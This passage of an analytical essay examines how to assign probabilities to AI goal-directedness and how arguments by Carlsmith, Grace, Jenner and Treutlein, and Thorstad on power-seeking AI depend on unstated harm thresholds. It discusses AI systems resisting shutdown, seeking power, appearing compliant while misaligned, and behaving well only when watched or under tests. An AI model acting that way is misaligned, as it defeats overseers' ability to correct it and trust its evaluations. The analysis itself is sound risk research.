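Rajcic and Søgaard go further, arguing that several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. In one of their examples, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. "It wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" may both be good descriptions, and an observer who divides 100% probability between them wrongly assumes that only one can be right.

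Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. Even if they are right, an observer can assign a probability to how good that fit is. Whether "it wants cheese" predicts the mouse's next hundred moves better than chance has a right answer, and an observer can be confident about it and turn out to be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument rules out a probability that the mouse is goal-directed independently of any model.

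Averaging over frames does not recover such a probability. Suppose that a system's probability of being an agent is 0.99 in one frame, 0.80 in another and 0.01 in a third. With equal weights, the average is 0.60, which is not the probability in any of the frames. Similarly, a seated train passenger may be moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track and 0 relative to the seat, but the average of 100 is not the passenger's speed relative to either.

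The average does make sense if one of the frames is correct and the observer doesn't know which. For instance, a questioner may have one frame in mind, and the weights are then the observer's credences about which one it is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* also suggests using Dennett's intentional stance to choose between frames, by preferring the one that predicts or explains most. If that principle picked out a single best frame, the weights could be credences about which frame that is, and evidence could change them. If several frames did equally well, the observer would have to choose the weights, and the 60% would depend on that choice.

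## Which kind of number arguments about AI risk need

People who worry about AI risk ask whether a system is an agent because they expect agents to behave dangerously. Much of that expectation rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It would benefit from staying switched on and from having money, which could pay for research assistants or more computers. An AI with almost any goal might therefore collect resources and resist shutdown, and a very capable one might take so much power that humans could never get it back.

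The argument assumes that AI systems will have goals. Bales and colleagues consider this an open question, and they cite Eric Drexler's view that building advanced AI without goals is both possible and desirable. But the question can be about the probability that AI systems will have goals or the degree to which they will have them, and people on both sides of the debate switch between the two.

### Six premises and their probabilities

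*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, very capable AI systems that plan as agents and understand the uses of power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
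| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises.

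None of these numbers is the probability that a particular system is an agent. The 65% and the 80% are about what people will be able to build and will have reason to build, so both would still be uncertain even if we had examined every existing system perfectly.

Agency is part of the description of the systems. For Carlsmith, a system plans as an agent if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It only has to come close enough to this description for an observer to predict its behaviour by assuming that it fits, and it needn't maximise a utility function or plan all the time. AlphaGo qualifies, but it models only the Go board and so has no understanding of power. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't qualify. Carlsmith doesn't decide whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies, because it may or may not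 represent the long-term consequences of its moves.

"Close enough" sets a threshold on something that varies by degree. Carlsmith writes that similarity to human planning lies on a spectrum and that awareness of power comes in degrees. The 65% is therefore a credence that people will be able to build systems above certain levels of planning, awareness and capability, although Carlsmith never expresses those levels as numbers. Carlsmith also lists unclear concepts in this area as one of the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead.

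Moving the cut-off shifts probability from one premise to another. If a stricter definition of planning lowered the probability of the first premise to 40% and the second to 50%, and nothing else changed, the product would fall to about 2%. But the systems that still met the definition would fit the argument about power better, so the later probabilities ought to rise. Some catastrophes would also drop out of the calculation, since Carlsmith accepts that systems outside the definition might seek power too. So two people can disagree about the 65% estimate for the first premise simply because they put the cut-off in different places.

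Other researchers avoid the cut-off by treating agency as a matter of degree and separately rating traits such as planning, coherence, flexibility and the scale of a system's goals. A calculator has none of these traits, and a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little of some. On this approach, "will advanced AI be agentic?" has a yes-or-no answer only once someone specifies how agentic a system must be to cause the harm in question.

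### An upward force and an unknown bar

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) bases an objection on that missing detail. Grace lists three reasons people give for expecting goal-directed AI: it is useful, training may produce it by accident, and there are "coherence arguments" that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more.

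Coherence arguments start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it has an apple, a trader can charge it a penny to swap the apple for a pear, and another penny to swap the pear for an orange. It will then swap the orange for a banana for free and pay a third penny to swap the banana for an apple, so it ends up with an apple again but three pennies poorer. An AI that noticed this would have a reason to revise its preferences, and enough revisions might turn it into something like a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a single utility function.

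Grace uses the same preferences to show that a revision can fail. The AI notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. It will now swap a pear for an orange for free. But it now prefers bananas to oranges, so it will pay a penny to swap the orange for a banana, and it will still pay to swap a banana for an apple and an apple for a pear. The trader still makes three pennies a round, and the AI's preferences are as inconsistent as before. Bales and colleagues report a more general criticism from Thornley and Bales, who argue that the link between avoiding such losses and maximising expected utility is less direct than simple coherence arguments assume.

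Even if agency tends to rise, proponents of the argument still have to show how far and how fast. No physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are too demanding. Grace therefore calls real goal-pursuing systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is near the bottom, and one that also controls the windows is higher. Far above both is a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Humans may not be very far along the spectrum, but they are far enough along it to be alarming.

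Grace objects that it is unclear how strongly AI systems are being pushed toward goal-directedness and how goal-directed they must be to become dangerous. Suppose that they start at 0.2 on a scale of goal-directedness and become dangerous at 0.7. If the level rises by 0.1 a year, they become dangerous in five years. If it rises by 0.01 a year, they take fifty years, and the level might also stop rising before it reaches 0.7. An argument that shows only that the level tends to rise is consistent with all of these outcomes.

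Economic pressure may well stop AI systems from reaching a very high level of agency. Grace points out that users want a system that achieves their objectives without too many harmful side effects, and that employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If utility maximisers are as hard to use safely as the pessimists believe, customers have a reason to buy something less agentic. Grace expects market pressure to lead to more agency than is good for society, because people other than the users bear some of the side effects, but sees no reason to expect a very high level.

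One reply to the fruit example is that a single failed revision doesn't matter. An AI that can rewrite itself quickly will make many revisions and stop only when it finds no more inconsistencies. If it is cleverer than we are, we won't find any either. This is a good reply for an AI that examines and rewrites its own preferences, but it is much weaker for an economy in which companies repeatedly choose which systems to build and sell, because the companies' preferences matter more there than the AI's. Much of the disagreement about coherence is therefore about how the most capable systems will come into existence.

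### The machine that tidies the house

Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough rules it might tidy a house reliably. But it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy, and it would have no tendency to become more coherent, because none of its rules lead it to think about improving itself. Grace calls it a "weak pseudo-agent" and takes the possibility of useful machines like it as a reason to doubt that superhuman AI will be goal-directed in the dangerous sense.

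Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, defend the case for catastrophic risk. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. The tidying machine easily meets this definition. They expect people to build goal-directed systems simply because people have objectives. They also agree that a system with an easy objective, such as driving a car from one place to another, can be safe.

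| Question | Grace | Jenner and Treutlein |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system goal-directed in the sense that matters? | Being enough like a utility maximiser | Fairly reliably achieving an objective |
| Does the tidying machine qualify? | No | Yes |
| Is a machine like that an existential threat? | No | Not with an objective that easy |
| Will advanced AI be goal-directed? | Unclear | Very likely |

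If two people expect exactly the same machines but define "goal-directed" differently, one might put the probability that advanced AI will be goal-directed at 40% and the other at 95%. A survey that asked only for this probability would record a large disagreement, and no experiment on a machine could resolve it, because it comes from the definitions.

They disagree about where danger begins. Jenner and Treutlein argue that it depends on the difficulty of the objective rather than on coherence. People will want AI to do things humanity can't do now, such as preventing all diseases. Competition also makes objectives harder. An AI that places advertisements well enough to win an election has to be better once the other party has one too. A system that reliably does what nobody else can do must, almost by definition, find new ways to do it, and they argue that most of those ways involve steps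 such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

This reply is useful because it explains how a system well short of utility maximisation could be dangerous. But difficulty alone doesn't make an objective dangerous to pursue. An AI could find a proof that no mathematician has been able to find without taking any step that gives it power over anyone. The argument applies best to objectives that require changing the world against opposition. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that their view of how hard the important objectives are rests on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than clear quantitative arguments, so they haven't established how high Grace's bar is either.

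The two sides also have different periods in mind. Grace asks whether a particular force will cause disaster within a particular time, while Jenner and Treutlein ask whether humanity will eventually reach a secure state, whenever that is. Suppose both sides thought some AI had a steady 2% chance each year of crossing the dangerous level. The chance of a crossing would be 18% over ten years and 98% over two hundred, so one side could sound relaxed and the other desperate even though they agreed about the yearly risk.

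The number of systems matters in the same way. If each of a hundred independent systems has a 1% chance of being above the dangerous level, the chance that at least one is above it is 63%. Grace's version of the basic case is about what "any given system" is likely to be, but one unusual system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A fuller argument would also have to address whether the other ninety-nine could stop it.

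### How much power a system would seek

A system can pursue its goal with perfect consistency and still be harmless, because harm depends on the goal as well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often run together three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** things such as power would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.
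- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** those agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad agrees that money would help with many personal goals, but wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Most people seek some money and influence, but hardly any seek permanent control of the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

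The argument depends on how much power a system would seek, which is different from how goal-directed it is. It also depends on how badly the system's goals differ from ours. By Thorstad's definition, an AI that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but nobody has to fear it. The argument needs systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad thinks the known examples of misaligned goals, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, fall far short of showing misalignment this severe.

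Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on swapping the rewards for different outcomes. In a simplified version, an AI can remain in any of four outcomes, one of which is shutdown. If we assign four different rewards to these outcomes in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the assignments. An AI that wants the highest reward will therefore avoid shutdown in the other three quarters.

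Thorstad answers with "Dreamland", which replaces the shutdown outcome with a large network of harmless outcomes in which the AI counts sheep and can never leave. If there are 1,000 of these and still only three other outcomes, 99.7% of the assignments favour Dreamland. A defender of the theorem can object that a sensible AI would value all the sheep-counting outcomes about equally because they are so similar. But if the number of harmless outcomes is unimportant, it is hard to see why we could learn much from the number of alternatives to shutdown.

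The larger problem is that a share of possible goals isn't a credence. Thorstad describes a person who can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three quarters of the ways of ranking those options put a crime first, but that doesn't mean the person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. The share would equal the probability only if upbringing were equally likely to produce every ranking. The same is true of AI training. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues needs a prior over goals for a similar reason.

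As direct evidence, Thorstad also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research when asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. The refusal shows that the model recognised the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with misaligned goals may appear compliant because compliance is useful to it, so good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems improve.

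Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but doesn't claim to have shown it is false. Someone who accepts all of these objections can still give it a probability of several per cent, which may be reason to worry if the harm is large enough.

### A credence about an amount

An argument of this kind seems to need a probability and an amount together. Let g be a system's degree of goal-directedness, from 0 to 1, and let t be the level above which the harm follows for a system with that goal and those capabilities. The relevant probability is then P(g > t). If the harm grows with g instead of starting at one level, the relevant number is the expected harm, which weights the harm at each level by the probability of that level:

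E[h(g)] = Σ P(g) × h(g)

Here h(g) is the harm that a system at level g would do, also measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities can come from a posterior over the amount, like the one for the mouse.

Somebody might describe each of two systems as "0.5 an agent" even though the first certainly has g = 0.5 and the second is equally likely to have g = 1 or g = 0.

| How harm depends on g | Expected harm if g is certainly 0.5 | Expected harm if g is equally likely to be 1 or 0 |
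|---|---|---|
| In proportion (h = g) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faster at higher levels (h = g²) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| None up to 0.7, full harm above it | 0 | 0.5 |
| None up to 0.3, full harm above it | 1 | 0.5 |

The two systems are equally dangerous only in the first row. If serious harm needs a high level of goal-directedness, the certain half-agent is much safer than the gamble. If a low level is enough, the half-agent is certain to do harm, while the gamble has an even chance of being harmless.

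This helps to explain why the two sides can draw opposite conclusions about the same system. Grace suspects that systems can be fairly goal-directed and very useful without being dangerous, which resembles the row with a threshold at 0.7. Jenner and Treutlein think that danger starts well before a system looks like a utility maximiser, which is closer to the row with a threshold at 0.3. (I chose the thresholds, and neither side proposes a scale.) Since there is no doubt about how goal-directed the half-agent is, an optimist could be reassured that it falls below the higher threshold, while a pessimist could be alarmed that it falls above the lower one.

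Nobody knows t, but an observer can have a credence about t as well as about g. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability that g exceeds t is g, and both systems again get 0.5. Complete uncertainty about a sharp threshold therefore has the same effect as harm that rises in proportion to g. But an observer who is sure only that t is above 0.6 still gets 0 for the half-agent and 0.5 for the gamble.

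Calculating P(g > t) can also show which unknown is more useful to investigate. Suppose g, the system's goal-directedness, is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and t, the level at which goal-directedness becomes dangerous, is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. If the two are independent, P(g > t) is 0.5. Measuring g exactly would change that probability to 0.33 or 0.67. Learning t would raise it to 1, leave it at 0.5 or lower it to 0. In this example, finding out how much goal-directedness is dangerous would be more useful than measuring the system more precisely. Most of the research on agency in this report is about g.

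The objection is more serious if it means that we have no evidence about the threshold t. The result of the calculation then depends on an unsupported assumption, and someone who thinks t is probably high will conclude that the risk is low. But leaving t out doesn't solve this, because anyone who infers "it is probably dangerous" directly from "it is probably an agent" has assumed a low threshold without saying so.

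Grace also doubts that the spectrum of pseudo-agents has only one dimension. A system might evaluate its options very consistently yet have no tendency to make itself more coherent. Another dimension might be how far into the future a system cares about results. Grace points out that a player who cares most about winning the timed chess game in progress shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources.

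If agency has several dimensions, g is a list of numbers, and researchers don't agree on how to weigh them. An argument about harm doesn't require them to agree, because h can take the whole list as input. Suppose that serious harm requires both persistence and long-term goals, and that we can estimate it by multiplying the two scores. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected harm of 0.09, while a system with 0.5 on both has 0.25, although both average 0.5. Using the whole list requires us to know how harm depends on every combination of scores, and we hardly know how it depends on one number.

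### When a verdict is enough

Some decisions require knowing only whether a system is an agent. If only agents can seek power in the way Carlsmith describes, a reliable finding that a system isn't an agent rules out that danger from the system, whatever its exact score. If an agent of any strength would do the harm, the threshold t is 0, and a finding that the system is an agent is enough to make the decision.

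Between those extremes, learning that a system is an agent is much less informative than learning that it isn't. The causal method of Kenton and colleagues classifies a mouse as an agent whether it adapts completely when the cheese moves or barely adapts, though few people would want the same safety precautions in both cases.

A judgment that an AI system is not an agent may overlook the combination of the system and its user. Carlsmith doesn't count a system as an agentic planner if it merely writes a business plan when asked, since it isn't using the plan to promote an objective of its own. In response to a similar case, Jenner and Treutlein argue that a person who carries out the AI's plans forms a goal-directed combination with it, and they mean their argument to cover that combination. A person could therefore correctly classify the AI as a non-agent and still help it do harm.

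### Testing and redesign

Retraining or redesigning a system changes how goal-directed it is, while testing it only changes what people know about it. Which of these is worth doing depends on why the system's expected harm is high.

Suppose that deploying a system brings a benefit of 0.3, that it does harm of 1 if g is above 0.3, and that the developer can always keep it back, for a value of 0. The developer can also run a test that reveals g exactly, or redesign the system so that g is 0.2. The redesigned system is less useful, and its benefit is only 0.2. Ignoring what the test and the redesign cost, the values are:

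| Choice | g is equally likely to be 1 or 0 | g is certainly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy it as it is | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Keep it back | 0 | 0 |
| Test it, and deploy it only if it is safe | 0.15 | 0 |
| Redesign it, then deploy it | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The test is worth 0.15 for the uncertain system because it has a 50% chance of showing that the system is harmless. It is worth nothing for the half-agent because the developer already knows its level of agency. If redesign reduced the system's usefulness more, leaving a benefit of only 0.1, testing would be better for the uncertain system, but redesign would still be the only way to get any benefit from the half-agent.

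Real tests aren't perfect, and a goal-directed system may be the hardest kind to test. Suppose the test always passes a harmless system but catches a dangerous one only 60% of the time, perhaps because dangerous systems sometimes behave well when watched. A system that passes still has a 29% chance of being dangerous. Deploying every system that passes is worth 0.01 on average, compared with 0.15 for the perfect test.

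Redesign has a related weakness if developers judge it by behaviour alone. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training would do much to prevent power-seeking. But such training might leave a system that seeks power only when nobody can see it. In that case, the developer would believe that g had fallen to 0.2 when only the evidence had changed, and would need a different kind of test to discover the mistake.

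### What deployed agents have changed

When Carlsmith and Grace wrote, the goal-directed AI in their arguments was mostly hypothetical. In 2021, Carlsmith judged that existing systems lacked planning or awareness of power, and thought this might indicate what would be economically important later. In one future that Grace described in 2022, most customers buy systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything.

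Companies have since put much effort into agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment of agents increased sharply during 2025 and that they became more autonomous over the same period. The trend continued into early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), more than twice as many research papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

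This is good evidence for Carlsmith's premise about incentives, at least for planning, and it counts against a future in which people hardly want agents. But it has much less bearing on Grace's main objection. The same essay describes another future, full of AI systems that plan strategically to increase Walmart's profits or help a party win an election, but never try to take over anything because such behaviour isn't part of the pattern they learned. A world with millions of deployed agents could be like that. The spread of agents raises the probability that g is well above 0, but the argument for catastrophe depends on g being above t.

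Calling a product an "agent" doesn't help much in estimating either the probability that it is an agent or the degree of its agency. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* calls definitions of AI agents "nebulous", though they tend to emphasise autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to complete long, complex tasks. A system could be called an agent mainly because it can work for hours without supervision.

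In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right property and covered all of it, and whether its results were likely to apply outside the laboratory. They then combined the ratings with the direction of the results.

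Uuk and colleagues rated agency "weakly plausible", along with strategic deception and loss of control overall. They found conflicting evidence on autonomous replication, and evidence that leaned slightly against situational awareness. They state that these labels are not probabilities, though they look like rough ones. The labels grade the direction and quality of the evidence, so they give neither the probability that a system has a property nor the degree to which it has it. Someone could be 90% sure for theoretical reasons that a system has some property and still agree that the experiments support it only weakly.

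Uuk and colleagues describe instrumental convergence as a tendency of a "sufficiently goal-directed agent". "Sufficiently" stands for t, and none of their labels is an estimate of it. No study they reviewed scored highly on whether its results would apply to real deployment. They suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could score highly, since a realistic test of whether an AI would escape human control might let it escape. The studies also tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and finding little danger in those systems would not rule out great danger from more capable ones.

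Researchers may therefore estimate a new system's g fairly accurately and remain very unsure of t. More testing then soon stops helping. Redesign doesn't have this problem, because if the system's goal and capabilities stay the same, lowering g can never increase the probability that g exceeds t, whatever t turns out to be.
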